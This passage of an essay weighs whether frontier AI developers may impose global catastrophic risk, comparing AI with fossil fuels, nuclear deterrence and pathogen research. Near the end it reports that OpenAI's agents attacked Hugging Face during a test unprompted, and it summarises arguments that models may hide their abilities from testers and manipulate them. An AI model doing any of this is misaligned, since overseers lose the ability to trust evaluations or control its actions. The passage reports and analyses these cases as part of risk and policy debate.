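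A 50-mile Sunday drive in a car that gets 15 miles to the gallon produces about 30 kilograms of carbon dioxide. If Broome's totals are spread evenly over 1,270 tonnes, the drive shortens somebody's life by 6 to 80 minutes in expectation. At Bressler's rate, it has about a 1-in-150,000 chance of causing a death, roughly ten times the chance that the same trip ends in a fatal crash on an American road. On these estimates the drive does some expected harm, though people who accept the risks of ordinary traffic need not conclude that it is wrong.

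### Gardiner's perfect moral storm

Even if every driver accepted these numbers, emissions might not fall much. Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Perfect Moral Storm*, blames three features of climate change. Its causes and effects are dispersed, so a tonne emitted in Texas contributes to harm in Zambia. Agency is fragmented among a vast number of people and organisations that cannot act as one. No institution has the power to coordinate them.

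Gardiner first applies this to countries, using the prisoner's dilemma. Every country would rather have all countries cut emissions than none, but each does better by polluting, whatever the others do. If they all act on self-interest, they get an outcome that each likes less. Their emissions are therefore poor evidence of acceptance, since countries in this position would keep polluting even if they all wanted the pollution to stop.

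Countries can in principle escape the dilemma by agreeing on penalties for those who pollute too much, but generations cannot make such an agreement because people alive today will never meet most of those they harm. The present generation gets the cheap energy, leaves most of the damage to later ones, and gains nothing if they limit their own emissions. Each later generation will face the same temptation. Gardiner cites an estimate by the climate scientist David Archer that 17% to 33% of fossil carbon will still be in the air after a thousand years. Villellas (2026), in *Las emisiones pasadas de los 178 mayores productores de petróleo, gas, carbón*, reports a PLOS Climate study that found past emissions from 178 large producers would still be adding 0.31 to 0.45°C to global temperatures in 2500.

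Finally, Gardiner worries that this complexity is convenient for people who benefit from a practice. They can dwell on whatever seems to excuse them, such as scientific uncertainty or other countries' failures, and ignore the rest. He suspects that even scholars prefer the story about competing countries because it leaves out future people, who have the strongest complaint.

Rendall applies Gardiner's model to nuclear deterrence. The part about dispersed victims fits well, but the part about fragmented agency fits much less well because so few people control the weapons.

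### Thirty-two companies

Emissions are also more concentrated than they seem to an individual driver. The six largest emitters, counting the European Union as one, produced 62% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2025, according to Pollution Online's *Six Of The 16 Major Emitters Reduced Their Emissions In 2025* (2026).

The Carbon Majors database counts emissions by company, tracing carbon to the producers that extracted it. Its latest edition, published in January 2026, attributes more than half of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 2024 to 32 companies, down from 36 the year before, according to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*. The five largest, including Saudi Aramco and Coal India, are state-controlled and accounted for 18%. The five largest investor-owned companies, including ExxonMobil and Shell, accounted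 for 5.5%. Since the Industrial Revolution, state-owned companies have been responsible for 31% of the total and investor-owned companies for 24%, according to Eco-Business' *Asian state-owned companies dominate global carbon emissions*.

These figures depend on who is counted as the emitter. Carbon Majors' *Methodology* explains that nearly 90% of the emissions come from customers burning the fuel. The researchers multiply the amount of oil, gas and coal each company extracts by the carbon dioxide each unit releases. A barrel of oil counts as 371 kilograms, after a deduction for oil that ends up in plastics and similar products. To avoid double counting, they leave out fuel that a company buys from other producers and resells.

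Counting emissions by producer attributes 371 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to a company that pumps a billion barrels of oil, although motorists and airlines release most of it. A country's ranking also depends on whether emissions are counted where fuel is extracted or where it is burned. National Herald's *US, China lead historical emissions* reports a calculation that fuel exported by Saudi Arabia has produced about 60 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide since 1850. The Saudi government responds that only about 1% of historical emissions occurred within its borders, which can also be true because the exported fuel was burned elsewhere.

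The driver and the oil company can both be responsible for the same tonne of carbon dioxide, and neither's responsibility reduces the other's. But adding the company's tonnes to the driver's would count the same emissions twice. The ICJ accepted that scientists can estimate states' shares of emissions, but for moral purposes we also need to know what would have happened if someone had acted differently. If a few drivers stay at home, almost nothing changes, but a small group of producers can evidently make a difference. When Arab producers cut their oil output in 1973, the world price roughly quadrupled within months.

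### Nine states, one laboratory

Even fewer people control nuclear weapons. The American president can order their use without the agreement of Congress, the cabinet or any general. One person also makes the decision in Britain and France, and a single leader or a small group makes it in the other nuclear states. Taxpayers, engineers and voters help maintain the arsenals, and McMahan thinks citizens who support deterrence share in the wrong, but none of them can order a launch.

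Sometimes the decision has fallen to someone even more junior. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine captain under harassment from American ships reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Historians dispute the details, but an officer in that position could affect more lives with one decision than any motorist could.

Dangerous pathogen research is spread among more organisations, but any one of them could cause the whole disaster. If a virus like Fouchier's or Kawaoka's escaped and started a pandemic, the laboratory could not claim that its contribution was small. The laboratories' risks also add up, so if each of ten has a 0.1% yearly chance of starting a pandemic, closing one removes about a tenth of the danger, provided no other opens to replace it.

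### How many people build frontier AI

Frontier AI development is much closer to nuclear weapons than to driving in the number of actors who create the risk. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models, from 12 developers, that used at least 10^25 computing operations in training, roughly the scale of GPT-4. The leading models have since grown more expensive. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the main American competitors at the frontier, and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not far behind. There is no agreed list of frontier developers, but a reasonable one would probably have between five and fifteen names.

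Computing power for AI is concentrated too. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues (2025) examined 500 AI supercomputers and found that about 75% of the computing power was in the United States and 15% in China. Companies' share had grown from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total, so these shares are approximate.

Some suppliers are harder to replace than the developers. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. The Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019 by refusing an export licence. If ASML stopped selling to everyone, AI development would probably slow more than if any single developer closed.

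Investors, employees and customers can also influence how much risk AI companies take. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within five days. The employees clearly had power over the company, though they did not use it to demand greater safety.

Customers look more like drivers, and Kagan's reasoning gives an upper limit on their share of the risk. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, which amounts to about 30 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. If a billion users were responsible for all of that risk, the average user would account for 0.03 deaths, about a tenth of the figure for an American's lifetime emissions. The real share must be lower, because investors would keep funding the companies for some time even if every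 customer left. It also varies enormously between someone who asks for a recipe and a business that spends millions.

### Whether the few are more to blame

When only a few people create a risk, they can stop, and sometimes have, which may make the risk seem more seriously wrong. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, without waiting for a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts eight days later. In 2012, 39 influenza researchers halted a whole line of experiments with one letter, whereas no group of 39 motorists could do anything comparable about fossil emissions.

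The number of people responsible for a risk does not change the Zambian farmer's chance of being killed by it. If the risk to her is unjustified, it is just as unjustified when a billion people impose it. The number does affect how much of the risk each person must answer for and which excuses they can offer. A driver can say that giving up her car would be a great hardship and would protect the farmer very little, but that excuse is not open to a president who can remove thousands of warheads with a speech.

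The power to stop also does not show that stopping would be right. Nye thinks that a president who gave up the whole arsenal unilaterally might make war more likely. If he is right, her control over the weapons gives her a heavier duty to manage them well, but no duty to abandon them immediately. The concentration of control among a few AI developers therefore does not prove that they act wrongly. It only means that they cannot use Sinnott-Armstrong's defense of the driver, that one's own contribution is too small to matter.

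### Whether competition makes each of them replaceable

AI developers have a different excuse: if one of them stopped, its rivals would carry on and the world would face the same danger. This excuse works differently from the driver's, although it is sometimes treated as a larger version of it. A motorist's emissions on a Sunday drive are tiny, but they add to everyone else's, because nobody would take the drive in her place if she stayed at home. A perfectly replaceable company adds no danger, however large it is, so if the developers' claim were true, running a frontier AI company would do less expected harm than her drive.

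The claim that a company's departure from the frontier would make no difference is unlikely to be entirely true. A company that leaves takes money, skilled people and ideas out of the competition at least for a while, and its rivals may feel less pressure to hurry. The claim is also hard to reconcile with another that developers often make, that the world is safer with them at the frontier. If their presence can make AI safer, they are not perfectly replaceable, and they have to consider whether it could also make AI more dangerous.

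Even if others would replace them, the heads of the leading AI companies might not be excused. In another of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit answers that they harmed him together, and that each acted wrongly as a member of the smallest group that could have spared him by acting differently. The heads of the leading AI companies may be such a group. If another company would take their place, the group must include its head too, but it would still be far smaller than the group of all the world's motorists.

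Five companies can at least try to agree, since there are only ten pairs of rivals among them. They would need a way to check on one another, and competition law may restrict what they can promise without a government's approval. These are real obstacles, but the United States and the Soviet Union overcame worse ones when they limited their arsenals. Sinnott-Armstrong excuses the Sunday driver's emissions but insists that she try to change the law. An AI executive who uses the same excuse would have to accept the same duty, and he has far more influence over the outcome. He could hardly claim that his rivals leave him no choice while lobbying against rules that would bind them all.

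## States and private companies as imposers of risk

Russell and Carlsmith object to private companies gambling with everyone's lives, presumably in part because they think a government might have the authority to take such a risk and a company could not.

### What a government has that a company lacks

An AI executive who decides that a 2% chance of extinction is worth taking is like a motorist who sets the speed limit outside a school for everybody. Even if the motorist chose a sensible speed, she would be forcing her private judgement on the others. Somebody has to set a limit, and a town council may do it because it acts for everybody under public rules.

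Voters can also remove a government that takes too many risks. In one exit poll from the American midterm elections of November 2026, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The Democrats won both houses, and many lawmakers have promised to investigate technology companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). At Meta, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so even the company's investors cannot vote him out.

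A government has a duty to protect its citizens, which can justify risking some of their lives, for example to resist an invasion. Company directors owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty.

Finally, states answer for their conduct under international law. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, concede that human rights law places no direct obligations on companies. The United Nations has asked businesses, in a set of published principles, to respect human rights, but each company decides how far to follow them.

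These arguments support democracies with independent courts but give little support to North Korea. Even in a democracy, a foreign victim may find it easier to sue a company than a government. American law lets people sue the federal government for negligence but excludes claims that arise in another country. Lliuya, the Peruvian farmer, lost his case against RWE, but the German judges accepted that a company could be liable to someone on the other side of the world.

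### A mandate from one per cent of humanity

The main objection to giving states special permission to impose global risk is that their authority comes only from their own citizens. Donald Trump won about 77 million votes in 2024, just under 1% of the world's population. A Zambian farmer could not vote in that election, so she has authorised neither the US nuclear arsenal nor OpenAI's next model.

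*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) illustrates the problem with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries gain and others suffer worse storms. The novel's American government is too dysfunctional to regulate him. Fung and Gray ask what would change if the United States were well governed and its people fully supported the project. He would then have a public mandate, but people abroad would face the same storms and still have no say.

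International law recognises each government's right to run its own country, but that right does not extend to damaging other countries, as the United States argued in the smelter case. Governments do have a better means of obtaining consent than companies do. Zambia can sign a treaty with the United States that limits what both may do, whereas a contract with OpenAI would not bind the company's rivals or the government that regulates it. This advantage matters little if the American government never seeks consent.

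### Who should have a say

According to the all-affected principle, everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion, but he noticed it has strange results. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that Latin Americans should vote in United States elections because the outcome mattered so much to them.

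Robert Goodin accepts this kind of result in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He points out that whom a decision affects depends on its outcome, which depends on who takes part. If voters refuse to let a company train a dangerous model, for example, the model harms nobody. The Zambian farmer would then seem to have had no claim to vote, although her claim rested on what might have happened. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. In practice, nearly everyone in the world would have a vote, through representatives, on nearly everything.

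Americans would have about 4% of the votes in a global electorate. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, observes that people who have the vote often resist extending it, because each new voter dilutes their power. This explains why a global franchise is unlikely, but it doesn't show that the people left out have no claim to one.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* objects on more theoretical grounds. It argues that Goodin's broad reading is the only coherent one but defeats the principle's original purpose, which was to draw boundaries between electorates. This is a serious problem when deciding who should vote on a town's parking rules, but it matters much less for a risk of human extinction, which affects everyone.

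People may also have different amounts at stake. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, consider whether to weight votes by how much a decision affects each person. If a decision could kill everyone, weighting might make little difference. But after a nuclear war, countries that import most of their food could starve while others coped, so weighting would give their people more votes on deterrence. Future people cannot vote. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that excluding them does not violate the principle because we cannot affect people who live several generations from now. Rendall would be unlikely to accept that, since he thinks deterrence exploits later generations.

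The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to those who must obey a government's commands. It explains why Americans vote in American elections and Zambians do not. A risk is not a command, so this principle gives a Zambian farmer no vote on American missiles or AI. People whom the missiles threaten might have a better claim, since deterrence is meant to control what their government does. But it would be odd if bystanders, who have threatened nobody, had a weaker claim than citizens of an enemy state.

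Laura Valentini, one of the philosophers Fung and Gray discuss, thinks people deserve a say in cooperative arrangements to which they contribute. She believes this entitled her, as an Italian living in Britain, to some influence over Brexit. On her view, a Zambian miner whose copper goes into data centres might have a claim, but a farmer probably would not.

Anna Stilz and Joseph Carens give less weight to participation. Carens thinks the most important question about immigration is what governments may decide, not who decides it. Stilz doubts that votes protect people's vital interests, because a minority can be outvoted and a worldwide electorate might know too little to vote well. Applied to global risks, their approach would give the farmer a right against unjustified danger, and even a majority of humanity could not vote that right away.

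This is a good reason not to rely on voting alone, but somebody still has to decide when a danger is justified. The farmer has little reason to trust that decision to people who never have to hear from her. Fung and Gray describe weaker kinds of influence than a vote, such as a right to speak or a requirement that decision-makers review the effects on outsiders. A government could offer these without a world parliament.

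### Private fuel under public licence

AI companies have precedents among private companies for imposing global risk. If only states could legitimately impose such risks, investor-owned oil companies would have been acting wrongly from the start. Even nuclear deterrence is partly a private business, since contractors build the missiles and manage Los Alamos and other weapons laboratories, although they cannot order a launch.

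Oil and coal companies usually need a government's permission to drill or mine, and under the ICJ's climate opinion the government can be responsible for granting it. According to IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States’ Climate Obligations* (2025), two of the Court's judges, Bhandari and Cleveland, added that an environmental assessment of a new oil field must include the emissions from customers burning the oil.

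### Satellites and reactors

States have accepted much fuller responsibility for private activity in space. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to let companies in. They compromised in Article VI of the *Outer Space Treaty* of 1967, which allows companies to operate in space only under the "authorization and continuing supervision" of a state. That state bears international responsibility for a company's activity as if it were the state's own, whereas under the ICJ's climate opinion a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate a company.

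The space scientist Moriba Jah reads the article as forbidding anyone to operate in space without authorisation. American regulators enforced a similar rule in 2018. The Federal Communications Commission had refused to let the company Swarm Technologies launch four satellites because it feared they were too small to track reliably. Swarm launched them from India anyway and later paid $900,000 to settle the case.

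States are also liable for damage by their space objects, as UNOOSA, the UN's space office, explains. They must pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was at fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canadians had no veto over the satellite, but Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars in compensation and eventually received 3 million.

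Civil nuclear power has stricter controls before anything goes wrong. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, states must prohibit anyone from running a nuclear power plant without a licence. In the United States the applicant has to satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the plant will be safe enough, and inspectors can shut it down later. In 1986 the commission also set a goal, though not a binding limit, for the danger to people living nearby. Their risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. With an ordinary accident risk of about 5 in 10,000 a year, that gives

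0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5 in 10 million a year.

The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, or about 5 in 100,000 a year. That is about 100 times the risk allowed under the nuclear commission's safety goal. The comparison is rough, because the goal applies to one plant and the forecast covers a whole industry. The commission did at least publish a figure that people could dispute.

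The convention also requires states to consult nearby countries that a new plant is likely to affect. In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from starting a nuclear fuel plant across the Irish Sea. The judges declined, but they ordered the two governments to exchange information about the risks and devise ways of dealing with them. Ireland did not get a veto, but it got a hearing and better information, which is more than most people have had about AI.

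Licences can also make it expensive for a government to reverse a decision. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion over its decision to close their reactors early. IISD warns that fossil fuel investors similarly use arbitration to challenge climate rules. A government that wants to be able to stop AI companies cheaply should therefore set the conditions before they build.

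### How governments authorise AI companies now

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a licence to train a frontier model. China is a partial exception, since companies there must pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public. Chinese officials have used these checks largely to control content.

The European Union has the strongest powers over AI companies in the West. Under its AI Act, companies that sell models trained with more than 10^25 operations must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Druzin and colleagues complain that the Act does not directly confront human extinction, but the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, covers loss of control. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million,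 whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Because American companies want European customers, these powers give one foreign public some influence over them. Zambia's market is too small to give its public similar influence. The Act might not cover a company that trained a dangerous model in California solely for its own use there.

A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York will apply similar rules from January 2027. Neither law requires state approval of a model in advance. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. In December 2025 President Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to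 Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Independent board committees "will aim to" meet by the same January date. Audits could reveal dangers, but nothing in the accord lets the government refuse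 permission. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding.

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law as of 2 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its original text would have barred states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, but on 19 November one of its sponsors outlined a version that would preserve stronger state laws.

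Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which would let the government block a model only if officials could foresee that it might soon cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. The bill would create a power to stop a company, which the accord lacks. But officials would have to show that a model was dangerous to prevent its release, whereas a nuclear reactor's operator must show that the reactor is safe before turning it on. Who has to prove their case may decide the outcome when nobody can estimate the danger reliably.

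### Whether international law already requires regulation

Druzin and colleagues argue that governments have no right to leave AI companies so free, because international law already obliges them to regulate. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Under the precautionary principle, states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm.
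2. The principle now covers health and dangerous technology as well as the environment, and it can require states to act, not just permit them to.
3. The right to life obliges states to guard against reasonably foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies, even if nobody has died.
4. This duty protects people abroad when the danger comes from the state's own territory.

Therefore states must assess the danger from AI and set up a system to license and supervise its developers.

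The second step is doubtful, as some of the article's footnotes show. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel said that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst limits the principle to the environment. Druzin and colleagues also want developers to prove their products safe before release, but acknowledge that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support.

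Human rights rulings give the third step some support. The European Court of Human Rights has found that states must protect people from dangerous activities such as a rubbish tip in Istanbul, where a methane explosion killed 39 people in 1993. But experts had warned the authorities about that tip two years earlier, and in 1997 the court ruled against people living near a Swiss nuclear plant because they had not shown that they faced a specific and imminent danger. Druzin and colleagues also cite a case that Torres Strait islanders brought against Australia over rising seas, in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered threats 10 to 15 years away. They do not mention that the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders.

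The fourth step is weakest for the United States and China, which matter most because they have most of the computing power for AI. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that a state can owe duties to people abroad who are harmed by activities on its territory, but the United States has never accepted the court's jurisdiction. It also denies that the main UN treaty on civil rights protects people outside American territory, and China has never ratified that treaty.

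An older rule may provide a stronger legal basis. In 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible for the deaths of British sailors because it had not warned their ships of mines in its waters. The Court said that no state may knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. This rule binds both the United States and China, and it isn't limited to the environment. It applies only when a state has knowledge of such acts, which a government could deny while experts disagree about AI. That denial becomes less credible as AI agents break into real companies and developers report the incidents.

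The law professor John McGinnis thinks governments should wait to regulate AI, because its benefits are substantial and certain while the existential risk is speculative, and regulators will know more later. Waiting makes sense when a technology's small accidents give warning of large ones. It is a much worse policy if the first loss of control could leave no chance to correct it. Even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Governments therefore probably have a duty to investigate the danger and supervise the companies, but the existing cases do not establish a duty to license every frontier model. A state could also do everything Druzin and colleagues ask without getting consent from anyone abroad.

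### Whether nationalisation would help

If private control is the problem, a government could take over frontier AI development. In 2024 an American congressional commission recommended a programme on a similar scale, like the Manhattan Project, to build artificial general intelligence, but it did not recommend taking over the companies. Under public ownership, profit would matter less, Congress would control the budget, and Americans could vote out the people in charge. It would then be more plausible than it is now to say that Americans had authorised the risk.

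Nationalisation would mostly change who endangers the Zambian farmer. She would still have no vote, and she might find a state harder to sue than a company. The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl nuclear plant, which contaminated much of Europe in 1986. Some Welsh sheep farmers lived with restrictions until 2012, and Moscow never compensated the foreign countries affected. A government project may also be more secretive than a private one, as the Manhattan Project was.

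A government that owns a dangerous technology also has to regulate itself. The American Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the agency up in 1974, largely because the two roles conflicted. A nationalised AI project would need a separate regulator with the power to stop it, which might be difficult to set up if officials believed they were racing China.

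International ownership would do more for people abroad than national ownership. In 1946 the United States proposed that a UN authority own or manage all nuclear work that could lead to weapons. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was running. A similar authority for AI could give countries such as Zambia a vote. Governments could also leave AI companies private and agree by treaty not to license a frontier model until other countries had approved it.

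## How AI development compares with the three precedents

A nuclear missile, an oil well and a frontier AI model can all endanger a farmer in Zambia, but in different ways. An AI company that cites one of the three precedents has to show that its own work shares the features that make that practice defensible.

### Threat, by-product and failure

Nuclear deterrence works only because the weapons are dangerous, so a government cannot remove all the risk and keep the benefit. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, does nothing for motorists, who would be just as happy with an electric car if it cost the same and went as far. If an AI escaped control and caused a catastrophe, that would be a failure, like a laboratory leak. Nobody at the company developing the AI wants that to happen, and customers would prefer a model that stayed under control.

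AI developers are therefore better placed than nuclear states in one respect. They need not intend anything terrible, so they avoid Kavka's paradox about intending what it would be wrong to do. But they also lose a nuclear state's best excuse, which is that the danger itself produces the benefit. So a company has to explain why it cannot deliver the benefit more safely, for instance by going more slowly. Its best answer is that danger and usefulness are hard to separate. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software for engineers to fix can also find them for an attacker. Gain-of-function research is the closest precedent here, since a virologist who wants to know which mutations help a virus spread may have to risk creating a virus that spreads more easily.

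In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, objects to comparing AI development to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He argues that the odds depend on how carefully companies train, test and guard their models, and that good choices can make the risk very small. This is a fair point, but it also applies to the precedents. Fouchier made much the same argument about his sealed cabinets, and governments can reduce nuclear risk by taking missiles off alert. Developers' ability to lower the risk also increases their duty, because they have no excuse for leaving any risk that reasonable care would remove.

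### Who would gain, and what delay would cost

Developers argue that AI's benefits would be vast. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, the Zambian farmer could gain far more from AI than from American warheads. New Humanist suggests these hopes may help explain why AI has provoked so much less protest than nuclear weapons and climate change.

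If AI will save lives, delaying it will cost some. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, so that each year's delay costs 30 million lives. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

30 million / 8 billion ≈ 0.4 percentage points.

At the median superforecaster's risk estimate of 0.38%, a year's delay would be barely worthwhile even if it removed the entire risk, but someone who puts the risk at 10% would favour the delay if it removed a twentieth of that risk. The reduction in risk needed to justify a delay is smaller if we count years of life instead of lives, because many of the people AI would save are old, and much smaller if we count future generations.

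The sum also combines people with opposite interests. A patient with months to live might accept a 20% chance of extinction for a good chance of a cure, while a healthy child has little reason to accept 1%. A reader commenting on one of Häggström's posts said he would accept a 1% risk and think seriously about 20%. Häggström replied that people should at least be asked "for permission before we set the world on fire".

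The farmer may also get the cure late. Effective combinations of HIV drugs reached rich countries in 1996, but most Zambians who needed them had to wait until well into the next decade. She would face the danger from a new model immediately. AI executives would face it too, which makes the risk more reciprocal than the risk from a distant coal plant. But sharing the risk does not entitle them to impose it on others, just as a reckless taxi driver is not entitled to risk his passengers' lives because he also risks his own.

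### What Häggström asks of developers

Häggström thinks Sam Altman should be even more careful than the taxi driver at the opening bridge, because nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model, the stakes are far greater, and Altman has not asked permission.

The point about stakes is less clear-cut than he suggests, because the possible gains are also greater. Suppose AI would add ten years to the life of someone who expects to live another 40. A 1% chance of extinction would reduce her life expectancy by 0.4 years, so she would still gain overall, whereas nobody should risk a 1% chance of death to save five minutes. But the driver could also wait for the bridge to come down again. Similarly, if AI companies could develop the same cures more slowly and safely, hurrying would only bring the cures sooner.

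Besides collective consent through elections, Häggström wants developers to be required to show convincingly, before they release a model, that the risk is small. He argues that their present tests cannot do this. No finite set of tests can cover everything people will ask of a model. A capable model might also hide its abilities, so testers can trust the results only if they already know that it is not deceiving them. Testing is itself risky if the model is good at manipulating people, because testers have to use it before anyone knows whether it is safe.

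These are good reasons not to treat a passed test as proof of safety, but they leave it unclear what evidence would satisfy him. A burden of proof that no company could meet would amount to a ban. In *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that such caution can do harm, as when campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s made reactors so expensive that countries burned more fossil fuel instead and worsened climate change. The people harmed by caution do count, but the world could survive a reactor accident and build safer reactors afterwards, while it might not get a second attempt at controlling a superintelligent system.

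### Aaronson's Faust parameter

Aaronson proposed the Faust parameter in the same post, defining it as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that someone would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own "might be as high as 0.02". Häggström instead attributes the figure to the hope that AI will save humanity from other dangers. Aaronson expresses that hope too, but he defines the parameter in terms of curiosity. The difference matters to the Zambian farmer, who may not care about quantum gravity but would benefit if AI prevented a nuclear war.

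Readers also mistook Aaronson's 2% for a forecast. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained that it was the risk he would tolerate. He separately estimated a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to be central to saving humanity, so he favoured continuing "with extreme caution".

Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, since independent risks of 2% would add up to a total risk of more than 50% after 35 releases. Keeping the total at 2% would limit each of those releases to a risk of about 0.06%. Several companies would have to share the 2%, and none of them can tell how much of it the others have used. The limit is therefore of little practical use unless somebody sets it for the whole industry.

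Aaronson also makes a version of the argument from precedent, asking who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power and cars. He suggests that curiosity should outweigh fear until AI does at least 0.001% of the harm that people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, so for cars alone the threshold would be about 12 deaths a year. This test makes sense for a product whose harms grow gradually, but it would give no warning of a system whose first serious failure killed everyone.

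### Why sceptics reject the comparison

Some people think AI does not belong beside nuclear weapons. According to New Humanist, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers AI less likely than an asteroid to destroy humanity. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute doubts a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values such as not killing everyone. If these sceptics are right, AI developers are not imposing a global catastrophic risk, so they need no precedent for it.

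Sceptics can fairly say that the evidence for the other dangers is stronger. Nuclear bombs have destroyed two cities, thermometers record the warming, and viruses have infected laboratory workers. The claim that a training run could lead to human extinction still rests largely on argument. In 2023 Aaronson wrote in *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason* that this account had too many gaps for him to fill. He has since moved towards the pessimists, and in a post on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* he conceded that Yudkowsky and Soares had seen further ahead than he had.

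Other sceptics distrust the people giving the warnings. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, observes that tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, and that the nuclear industry played down its dangers. AI executives instead advertise the dangers of their industry, which he thinks diverts politicians from present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success caused both the boom and the alarm. Even if executives benefit from exaggerating, that only makes their own warnings less reliable and does not show that independent scientists who share the worry are wrong.

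In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had told them to. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. The attack counters part of the sceptics' case, because it shows that a leading developer can lose control of its systems for a time. Whether such a loss could become permanent and fatal is still disputed.

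An AI company would find it awkward to argue, as the sceptics do, that the danger is imaginary. New Humanist reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%. He can still argue that careful work would lower that figure.

### Whether anyone could undo the damage

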